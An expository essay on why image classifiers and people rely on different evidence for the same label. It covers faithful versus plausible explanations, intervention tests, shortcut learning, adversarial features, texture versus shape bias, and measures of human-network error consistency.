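# When people and neural networks see different reasons in the same image, and what that means for trusting explanations in safety-critical uses

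## What it means for a person or a network to have a reason for a label

A neural network that labels images learns from examples which patterns go with which label. No programmer writes down what a stop sign looks like, so nobody can look up why the network called a picture a stop sign. Researchers have built methods that produce an explanation after the fact, usually a sentence or a heat map (an overlay that marks each region's supposed contribution to the output). Readers tend to compare that explanation with the reasons a person would give, and the two can differ even when the person and the network agree on the label. In medicine, transport and decisions about people, someone still has to decide whether to rely on the system.

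In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) gave an image of a no-right-turn sign to a network trained to distinguish 14 kinds of traffic sign, and asked why the sign was not a stop sign. They suppose a person would answer that the letters STOP are missing. The network's heat map marked the bottom left corner of the picture, where a stop sign would have a slanted edge.

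The method puts a question to a network by calculating how the network's internal settings would have to change for it to call the same picture a stop sign. It then marks the regions that contribute most to that change. Which regions it marks depends on the alternative label. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) had earlier compared a no-right-turn sign from the same dataset with the class nearest to it, and the heat map marked the missing lower part of the arrow.

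AlRegib and Prabhushankar trace the odd corner to the dataset. Of its 14 signs, only the stop sign is an octagon (they call it a hexagon), so a straight side at the bottom left is enough to identify it without the letters. This is a good guess, but they report no test with an altered sign, and the yield sign, an upside-down triangle also among the 14, has a sloping side at the lower left too.

### From pixels to a label

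A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in an earlier Belgian sign benchmark, becomes 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset of 14 signs and tested a small network on it. Two convolutional layers slide filters over the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. Two fully connected layers combine those responses from across the image, and a last step, softmax, turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The network is a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns one score for each class, ŷ = *f*(*x*). The label *P* is the class with the highest score, *P* = argmax ŷ.

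Training adjusts the parameters θ, the numbers inside the filters and layers. For each training picture, a loss function *J*(*P*, *y*) measures how far the output is from the true label *y*. The training program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, using the update θ′ = θ − ∂*J*/∂θ, in practice with the gradient multiplied by a small step size. Since the formula doesn't refer to letters or octagons, the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, including a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training pictures but isn't what the label is about.

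A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. One part converts the image into vectors of the same kind that represent pieces of words. A language model then writes the answer piece by piece, each time scoring its whole vocabulary and choosing a likely continuation. *SignReasoner* (2026) reproduces one such model's description of a no-trucks sign, which mentioned the circular shape, the red border, and the black truck with a diagonal line across it. Although the description reads like a list of reasons, it is itself output, and the label could have come from the truck alone.

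### What counts as a reason

The basing relation is philosophers' term for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists several accounts of this link, two of which give different answers in the case of the sign. On the dispositional account, a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason. A rival account appeals to what the person would say in defence of the belief. The dispositional account can also apply to networks, since it requires no inner speech. From here on, "reason" therefore means the evidence in an image on which a label depends, so that the label would tend to change if the evidence changed.

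By that standard, people can be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one of their examples, in which passers-by judged articles of clothing and strongly favoured whichever lay furthest to the right. Nobody mentioned position. They gave various other reasons, and nearly everyone denied the influence of position when asked about it. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, studied choice blindness by secretly swapping the option a person had picked and then asking for reasons. The reasons people gave for choices they had not made hardly differed from the reasons they gave for their real ones.

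More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) had people choose between homes or films and then report how much each attribute had counted. In three studies of about 300 people each, the average correlation between those reports and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. But choosing a home is slow and deliberate, and the same paper lists early visual processing among the things people cannot report. So "because the letters are missing" is a hypothesis about human recognition as well. People can also misdescribe a sign they recognize. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (2024), a set of test questions about road signs, includes a reference answer that describes a "hexagonal stop sign". AlRegib and Prabhushankar also miscounted the sides, and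 presumably everyone who made this mistake can still recognize a stop sign on the road.

The actual reason for a decision can differ from the reasons that would justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Lower child obesity would justify the tax, but the government may have acted because some of its members own shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks. In the sign case, the outline is good evidence for the label. According to trafficsign.us, an unofficial site about road signs, special shapes such as the octagon exist so that travellers can recognise certain signs quickly, and *MorphoSHAP* (2026) notes that the law standardises sign geometry. A network that relies on the outline therefore has a different reason from the one people cite, but not obviously a worse one. A single edge in one corner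 is weaker evidence, since a branch or mud could hide it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the decision depended on, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw this distinction for language systems and point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. If the sign network relies on the slanted edge, a heat map that marks the bottom left corner is faithful, though most people would find it baffling. On a real stop sign, a heat map that marks the letters would convince most people, but it would be unfaithful because the network still relies on the edge.

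Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that convince people without being faithful to how the model worked. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge cannot tell by looking whether the explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and make better decisions, although none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model worked. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how researchers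 often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those that people made. This measure has a similar weakness, because it favours highlights that look like people's, whatever the network had used.

For models that answer in words, "faithful" has two easily confused meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the input from faithfulness to the model's own decision process. The explanation "The sign has the word STOP on it" can be true of the picture without being the reason the model answered "stop sign". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way language models learn makes their explanations of themselves plausible by default but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

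### Changing one thing at a time

Finding out what a decision depended on requires an intervention test, in which a researcher changes one thing, such as a region of the image, keeps the rest the same, and observes whether the decision changes. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports an account by the philosopher Kevin McCain based on the same idea. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version of the test for heat maps, called erasure. If the map is faithful, deleting the regions it ranks highest should change the decision, and deleting those it ranks lowest should not.

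Three edits to a picture of a stop sign would separate the candidate reasons:

| Edit | If the label depends on the letters | If it depends on the whole outline | If it depends on the lower-left edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint out the letters, keep the octagon | Label changes | Label stays | Label stays |
| Put the letters on a round red sign | Label stays | Label changes | Label changes |
| Square off the lower-left corner only | Label stays | Score drops somewhat | Label changes |

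Ordinary photographs cannot show whether the octagon or the word is the reason for the label "stop sign", because real signs always have both. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Attack logics, not outputs* when they needed examples of shapes, colours and symbols as separate concepts, so they generated impossible signs, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

If editing a feature changes the label, that is fairly strong evidence that the network relied on that feature. An unchanged label is harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a five-legged table that stands without its centre leg and also without its four corner legs, because the remaining legs are enough to support it. Similarly, a network that responds to both letters and outline, either of which would suffice, keeps its label when only one is removed. The researcher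 has to remove each separately and then both together, and check the network's score as well as the label.

Editing an image also introduces unintended changes. AlRegib and Prabhushankar, who rely on calculation without altered images, object that it is hard to know whether an effect comes from the intended change or from something uncontrolled, and that testing every possible change is impractical. Even the choice of filler for the missing parts can affect the result. *MorphoSHAP* presents a method that divides a network's score among shapes in the image. On a measure of how quickly the network's confidence returns as the marked parts are restored, the method scored 0.875 with grey filler and 0.786 with black, mainly because the black patches made the satellite pictures in the test look unlike normal ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still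 describes checking faithfulness as an open problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg would instead treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and judge whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input.

### Four links between the picture and the reader

Trust in an explained decision depends on the evidence the network uses, the decision it reaches, the explanation of that decision, and the reader's interpretation of the explanation. Each can fail while the others hold. The evidence may be a pattern that merely accompanied the label in training. The decision can be wrong even when the network relies on suitable evidence, if the image is bad enough. Temel and colleagues found that video-coding errors, which displace parts of the image, cut the accuracy of every method they tried by at least 30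 percent at the mildest level. The explanation may misrepresent a sound decision. And a reader can misunderstand a faithful explanation, because a heat map shows which part of the image mattered but not what about that part mattered. The glow in the bottom left corner could stand for a missing edge, a colour, or the background behind the sign. AlRegib and Prabhushankar interpreted it as the missing edge because they knew which shapes the dataset contained.

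When a heat map misses the relevant part of an image, it can be hard to tell whether the network did not use that part or the map misreported what it used. The same article shows a scan from a COVID patient that a network classified correctly, but heat maps from two methods both miss the region that shows the disease. The network still gave the right answer when the scan was fed back with the heat map as a mask, and the article concludes that it had learned to classify correctly "but with the wrong features". The test shows that the marked parts were enough for the label, but not whether the diseased region would have been enough too, which is the same problem as in the five-legged table example.

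Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that a bad basis does not make a belief false. For the same reason, counting correct labels cannot expose a network's wrong reason for them. As long as the letters and the octagon always appear together, a network that relies on either one labels stop signs correctly. The difference shows when only one of them is recognizable, for example because the sign is bent or half hidden. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that high accuracy on benchmark datasets may not carry over to real roads.

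Dankworth and colleagues measured how large the drop can be. They pasted a 5-by-5-pixel rectangle into pictures of German traffic signs, using a different colour for each class, and trained five kinds of network on these pictures. They then tested the networks on the original data, apparently the signs without the rectangle, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms. A vision transformer scored 0.132, compared with 0.917 after ordinary training, and ResNet-8 scored 0.296, compared with 0.831. M3, a convolutional network, did no worse, scoring 0.989 compared with 0.985. On pictures that still have the rectangle, a network can reach the same label by using either the rectangle's colour or the sign.

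## Why training leads networks to evidence that people do not use

When Dankworth and colleagues pasted coloured rectangles onto traffic signs, some of their networks came to depend on the rectangles. The training had worked as it should, because it rewards any evidence that leads to the right label.

### Any feature that lowers the loss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe a simplified network that shows why. It sorts images *x* into two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each feature *f* turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that the average over all images is zero. The network multiplies each feature by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and answers +1 if the total is positive. Its loss is

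*L* = −E[*y* · (*b* + Σ *w* · *f*(*x*))]

where E stands for the average over the training images. The slope of this loss with respect to one weight is −E[*y* · *f*(*x*)]. Each training step therefore raises the weight in proportion to E[*y* · *f*(*x*)], which is large when the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. Nothing else about the feature enters the formula. A tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

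In an invented example, a hospital supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from patients with pneumonia and 500 from healthy people. One of its scanners prints a small marker in the corner of the image, and staff mostly use that scanner for very ill patients, so the marker appears on 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the healthy ones. Visible signs in the lungs point to the right answer for 85% of the images in each group. If *y* is +1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy, and *f*(*x*) is +1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, then E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the marker and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 for the lung signs, so the marker's weight grows faster from the first training step.

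A network that uses only the marker labels 450 pneumonia images and 450 healthy images correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. At a second hospital, where the marker is unrelated to disease, its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. A network that uses only the lung signs would score 85% at both hospitals. But anyone who compared the two networks only on images from the first hospital would choose the one that uses the marker.

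In practice a network would probably use both the marker and the lung signs. The table below gives the usual loss for classifiers, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The table assumes that the two mislead independently of each other.

| Evidence used | Loss at first hospital | Accuracy at first hospital | Accuracy at second hospital |
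|---|---|---|---|
| Lung signs only | 0.42 | 85% | 85% |
| Marker only | 0.33 | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 0.22 | 90% | 50% |

A network that uses both the marker and the lungs has the lowest loss, but it assigns exactly the same labels as one that reads only the marker. When the two disagree, the marker is more likely to be right, so the network follows it. The lung signs only change its confidence. When both point to pneumonia, the network is about 98% confident, but at the second hospital it is right in only 85% of these cases. A researcher who edited the lungs in an image would see the score change and might wrongly conclude that the lungs decide the label.

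### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe many failures of this kind as shortcut learning. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures. The network could classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would use shape, but nothing in those pictures favours that rule over the others. A network's design can rule out some shortcuts. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have used location in this way.

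Ordinary photographs contain shortcuts too. Cows usually stand on grass, and networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. One network labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. A network trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. Collecting more pictures in the same way does not solve the problem, because most of the new cows will also be on grass and the grass will be as predictive as before.

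### Equal scores from different evidence

In the scanner example, using the marker improves the test score, so every well-trained network should learn to use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They point out that networks can also fail when the training data contain a good solution. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary tests but may behave differently elsewhere. For example, either the letters or the octagon is enough to identify a stop sign, and which one a network uses might depend on the random numbers that set its starting parameters.

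D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the photograph collection ImageNet, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

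Another test used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The copies' scores stayed close together, but two copies gave different labels to 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Some of that increase comes from the copies making more mistakes. The results show that networks with equal test scores can have learned different things, but finding out which features each copy used would require intervention tests on each one.

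### Patterns too faint for people

People can see a marker or a patch of grass once someone points it out, but other predictive patterns are much harder to see. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network mislabels it. The standard method resembles training but adjusts the pixels instead of the parameters. A program calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the score of a chosen wrong class, makes that change, and repeats, keeping the changes within a fixed limit.

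Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples, which many researchers had regarded as flaws in the networks, work by changing patterns that really do predict the label. They call a feature useful if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is positive, meaning that the feature's value *f*(*x*) tends to match the label *y*. A feature is robustly useful if this stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. An animal's ears are robustly useful because a tiny change to the pixels does not remove them. Other useful features are so faint that a tiny change reverses them, but ordinary training treats both kinds alike.

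To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. The resulting dataset looks full of mistakes to a person, with pictures of dogs labeled "frog", for example. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

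In a stricter version, every image of a given class got the same new label, so every dog, for instance, was labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the faint alterations must have contained information about what real frogs look like.

The random version is weaker evidence, because the alterations may also have slightly strengthened features that people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this with a simple classifier that used only features that small changes to an image cannot reverse. It classified 23.5% of the test photographs correctly after training on the random version, but only 6.8% after training on the stricter version, which is worse than guessing.

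Nakkiran (2019) raised the main objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, using alterations designed to fool one network without affecting ten others trained for the same task. Only 0.8% of these alterations also fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% of standard ones. When Nakkiran repeated the stricter experiment with these alterations, the new network classified 2.5% of real photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for standard alterations. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a single network and contain no useful information about the classes. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed otherwise. This seems fair, since the stricter experiment only has to show that faint patterns can be enough to guide a network.

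Later work suggests that both kinds of alteration are common, those that change predictive features and those that exploit quirks of a single network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, checked whether an alteration that fooled one network also shifted the outputs of four others trained from different random seeds. If it did, the alteration had probably changed a predictive feature. Many of the smallest successful alterations exploited quirks of one network, while most of the larger ones changed predictive features.

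Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can change many of them slightly to produce a large change in one. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which the researchers chose in advance which features were fragile. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly those features, which left it with fewer features to represent.

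Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the faint patterns are. They made one set of images that contained only faint patterns and another that contained only robust ones. When networks were trained with labels, the faint set gave 65% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, and the robust set gave 88%. With a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from pictures, the faint set's figure fell to 14%, while the robust set's was 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that the faint patterns are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training.

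People can perceive adversarial patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. The result doesn't show that people would use such patterns to recognise an object themselves.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on these patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. For example, a heat map that marks a cat's head would not show whether the network relied on the ears or on a faint pattern in the fur.

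### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested a common view among researchers that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The test used "cue-conflict" images, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the network ResNet-50 and 17.2% for another network, VGG-16.

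The training photographs help explain the result. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 followed the shape 81% of the time, although its design had not changed.

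In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three problems with the original test that suggested networks rely on texture and people on shape. Researchers had widely accepted that conclusion for several years. The "texture" in the test images also contained colour and pieces of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to work with. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

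Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. In other versions, they smoothed away texture or removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a vision-language model that learned to match pictures with captions.

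| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Removing texture hurt the older ResNet-50 about as much as removing overall shape, and removing local shape hurt it far more. But a network that can use either texture or shape loses little when only one is missing, so Burgert and colleagues also removed two kinds of information at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. The method has weaknesses. Shuffling pieces of an image adds artificial edges between them, and the researchers had mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 already labelled with high confidence.

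Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both tests and add that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When people named the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

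The networks in the 2018 study did choose the texture category for those images, but the re-examination suggests that they probably relied partly on local shape, such as a curve or a corner. People need local shape too, and better training considerably narrowed the gap between them and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 depended more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial images, so results from everyday photographs may not apply to a hospital scan.

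CLIP came closest to people in every column of the table. Burgert and colleagues suggest that matching pictures with captions rewards a network for learning what a picture is about and makes surface details less important. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) supports this with a small cue-conflict test, in which using language during training moved networks from relying on texture towards relying on shape. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared errors on distorted pictures and found that vision-language models resembled people most consistently, though still less than people resemble one another. CLIP does not write answers, so its results may not hold for models that do.

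Models that learn to produce images also seem to rely more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports this for the cue-conflict test. One likely reason is that a classifier only needs to find some difference between cats and elephants, while a model that draws a cat must get the whole animal roughly right.

### How people come by their reasons

Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint. Students who memorise a chapter can do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding it. People also recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, but they cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing.

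One difference is that people learn from a lifetime of varied experience rather than a fixed training set, as Xu and colleagues point out. A child may hear the word "cow" only a few times, but has probably seen the same animal from several sides and at different distances. When the cow walks, its parts move together and the grass stays behind, so the child can tell them apart without a label. Seeing with two eyes gives depth, and handling a toy cow shows that its shape stays the same when the light or background changes. A network trained on single photographs gets none of this directly. These differences are a plausible explanation for why people rely on shape, but comparing adults with trained networks cannot show how much each difference contributes.

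People also know something about causes. A radiologist at the invented hospital might notice the marker and even use it, since it is evidence that the patient is very ill. But the radiologist would know that the marker comes from the scanner and that staff send the sickest patients there, and would stop relying on it at a hospital that uses its scanners differently. The network has only the 90% and the 10%, and it cannot learn from those numbers alone that they depend on where staff send patients.

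## How far human and network reasons differ, and how this is measured

A radiologist can point to the part of a scan that led to a diagnosis, and a heat map marks the parts that supposedly led a network to its diagnosis. The two are hard to compare directly because a person might circle a whole lung while a heat map highlights scattered pixels. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by cutting photographs into pieces and ranking the same pieces twice, once by what people chose and once by what networks used.

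### Ranking the pieces of a picture

The study used 300 ImageNet photographs, six from each of 50 familiar classes, and three networks that labelled all of them correctly. A program divided each photograph into 50 segments that roughly followed the outlines of objects. In the first task, 68 online workers saw photographs with their labels and clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. Five workers ranked the segments of each photograph. The networks' rankings came from SHAP, a method that divides a network's score among parts of the input according to their average contribution.

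The networks were VGG19, Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2. The paper calls the last one ResNet, but it is a hybrid design, different from the ResNet-50 used in the texture experiments. On easy photographs, people also chose 89% of Inception-V3's top five segments, but only 43% of VGG19's. People chose about 18 of the 50 segments in an average photograph, so five segments picked at random would score at least about 36%. VGG19 scored only slightly higher than that, although it gave the same correct labels as the other two networks.

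In the second task, 309 other workers tried to name the object while a program uncovered one segment at a time, following either people's ranking or one of the networks'. Workers earned a bonus for needing the fewest segments. People's ranking did not help the workers most, though one would expect it to.

| Order of segments | Share of top five that people also chose (easy / difficult images) | Images recognised within five segments | Images recognised in total | Average segments needed (easy images) |
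|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 33 | 217 | 9.6 |
| Inception | 0.89 / 0.83 | 21 | 236 | 10.7 |
| Inception-ResNet ("ResNet") | 0.87 / 0.81 | 62 | 222 | 8.7 |
| VGG | 0.43 / 0.44 | 16 | 244 | 13.1 |

With Inception-ResNet's order, workers recognised 62 images within five segments, compared with 33 for the human order. Zhang and colleagues looked at the images where the difference was large and found that people had mostly chosen parts of the object itself, while the network had also chosen its surroundings. For a kimono, people picked the garment, and the network included the faces of the women wearing it. Without the faces, a patch of patterned cloth could be a curtain. But for a boathouse, people's segments, which mostly showed the building, worked better than the networks' segments of sky, river and grass.

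The result of 62 against 33 overstates the advantage. On average, workers needed only about one segment fewer with Inception-ResNet's order than with the human one, and on difficult images the gap almost disappeared. VGG's lead in the total is also doubtful, because SHAP ranked nearly all of VGG's segments but only some of the other networks', and the program uncovered the unranked ones at random.

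Inception and Inception-ResNet matched people's choices of segments almost equally well, but one network's segment order led to 21 quick recognitions and the other's led to 62. Overlap with people's choices is therefore a poor guide to which segments identify an object.

Zhang and colleagues caution that people may use more context than they report. Someone who recognises a kimono partly from the wearer's face may still click only on the cloth, because the word "kimono" refers to the cloth. The instructions encouraged workers to include context, but the workers already knew the label, could see the whole picture, and weren't told that others would have to guess from the pieces. They might have chosen differently if they had known this. The experiment therefore shows that the segments people name as important are not always the ones that help people most, but it doesn't show that the network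 had better reasons than people.

### Counting shared mistakes

Researchers can compare people and networks by their mistakes, without using clicks or heat maps. If a person and a network use the same evidence, they should find the same pictures hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency, which is how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

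Suppose the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the agreement that a researcher observes:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two observers are always right or wrong on the same images. For example, two observers who are each right on 80% of images would by chance both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they agree on 75%, then κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. On 200 images, each makes 40 mistakes, and 15 of these are on the same images, compared with 8 expected by chance.

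Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 1,280 cue-conflict images from the 2018 texture experiment. The average κ was 0.33 between pairs of people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, hardly above chance. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.08 with people, so eight years of progress had not made networks more consistent with people on these images. Consistency between people and networks did rise with accuracy on silhouettes, but not on line drawings.

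A low κ is fairly good evidence that two observers work differently, as long as other pairs score much higher on the same images, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they work alike. Geirhos and colleagues give the analogy of two sorting methods that always produce the same result by different steps. Texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that uses texture and a person who uses shape could fail on the same blurry pictures.

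The measure has other limits. It records only whether an answer is right, so if one network calls a cat a clock and another calls it a bottle, they count as agreeing. That may be why networks can look so alike on this measure even though D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 often gave different labels to the same ObjectNet picture. Also, κ cannot reach 1 when the accuracies differ. People were right on 75% of the silhouettes and networks on 54%. At those accuracies, κ could be at most about 0.56, even if a network failed on every silhouette that people missed.

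Xu and colleagues addressed two of these problems when they compared errors on distorted pictures. They added a second measure, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong label on images they both got wrong. They also graded the distortions by difficulty, because it is not obvious how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. For each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, they used data from four people to measure how far accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures.

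Which networks made the most human-like errors depended on how difficult the pictures were. On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image instead of sliding filters over it. On harder pictures the order reversed, which an average over all the distortions would have hidden. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest pictures, where people were only guessing and no longer agreed with one another.

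### Borderline pictures and particular mistakes

Two observers can also use the same evidence but need different amounts of it. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) tested this with a modern version of the duck-rabbit drawing, which people can see as either animal. They produced 300 pictures by giving an image generator mixtures of the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit", from 30% to 70% rabbit. People chose between the two animals. For eight ImageNet classifiers, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the duck classes and all the rabbit classes, then simulated choices from the two totals.

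People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" close to the even mixture. The classifiers switched earlier, so they called some pictures rabbits that people still called ducks. Most of them also switched more abruptly. The classifiers differed from people in a similar way on a second series, which mixed elephants with rabbits, though their bias was smaller.

The even mixture is only a midpoint in the generator's encoding of the words, so being near it did not make people's answers more correct. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the shift comes from the classifiers' training or from peculiarities of generated pictures. Either way, a person and a network can use the same evidence near a boundary and still give different labels.

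In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) tried to predict the particular mistakes people make, such as calling a degraded picture of a bear a dog. Hou trained two versions of each of four small vision-language models, one on people's answers to each picture and the other on the correct labels. The pictures came from a collection with about 84,500 human responses in 16 categories. Hou then tested the models on a type of picture that was in the collection but not in the training data. The versions trained on people's answers predicted human choices better in 31 of 36 comparisons, and the other five were inconclusive.

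The result reversed in a separate experiment with 145 people and different pictures. Models trained on correct labels predicted people's choices better overall than models trained on people's answers in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. These comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same four models. But on pictures that a person had got wrong, the models trained on people's answers still matched the specific wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often.

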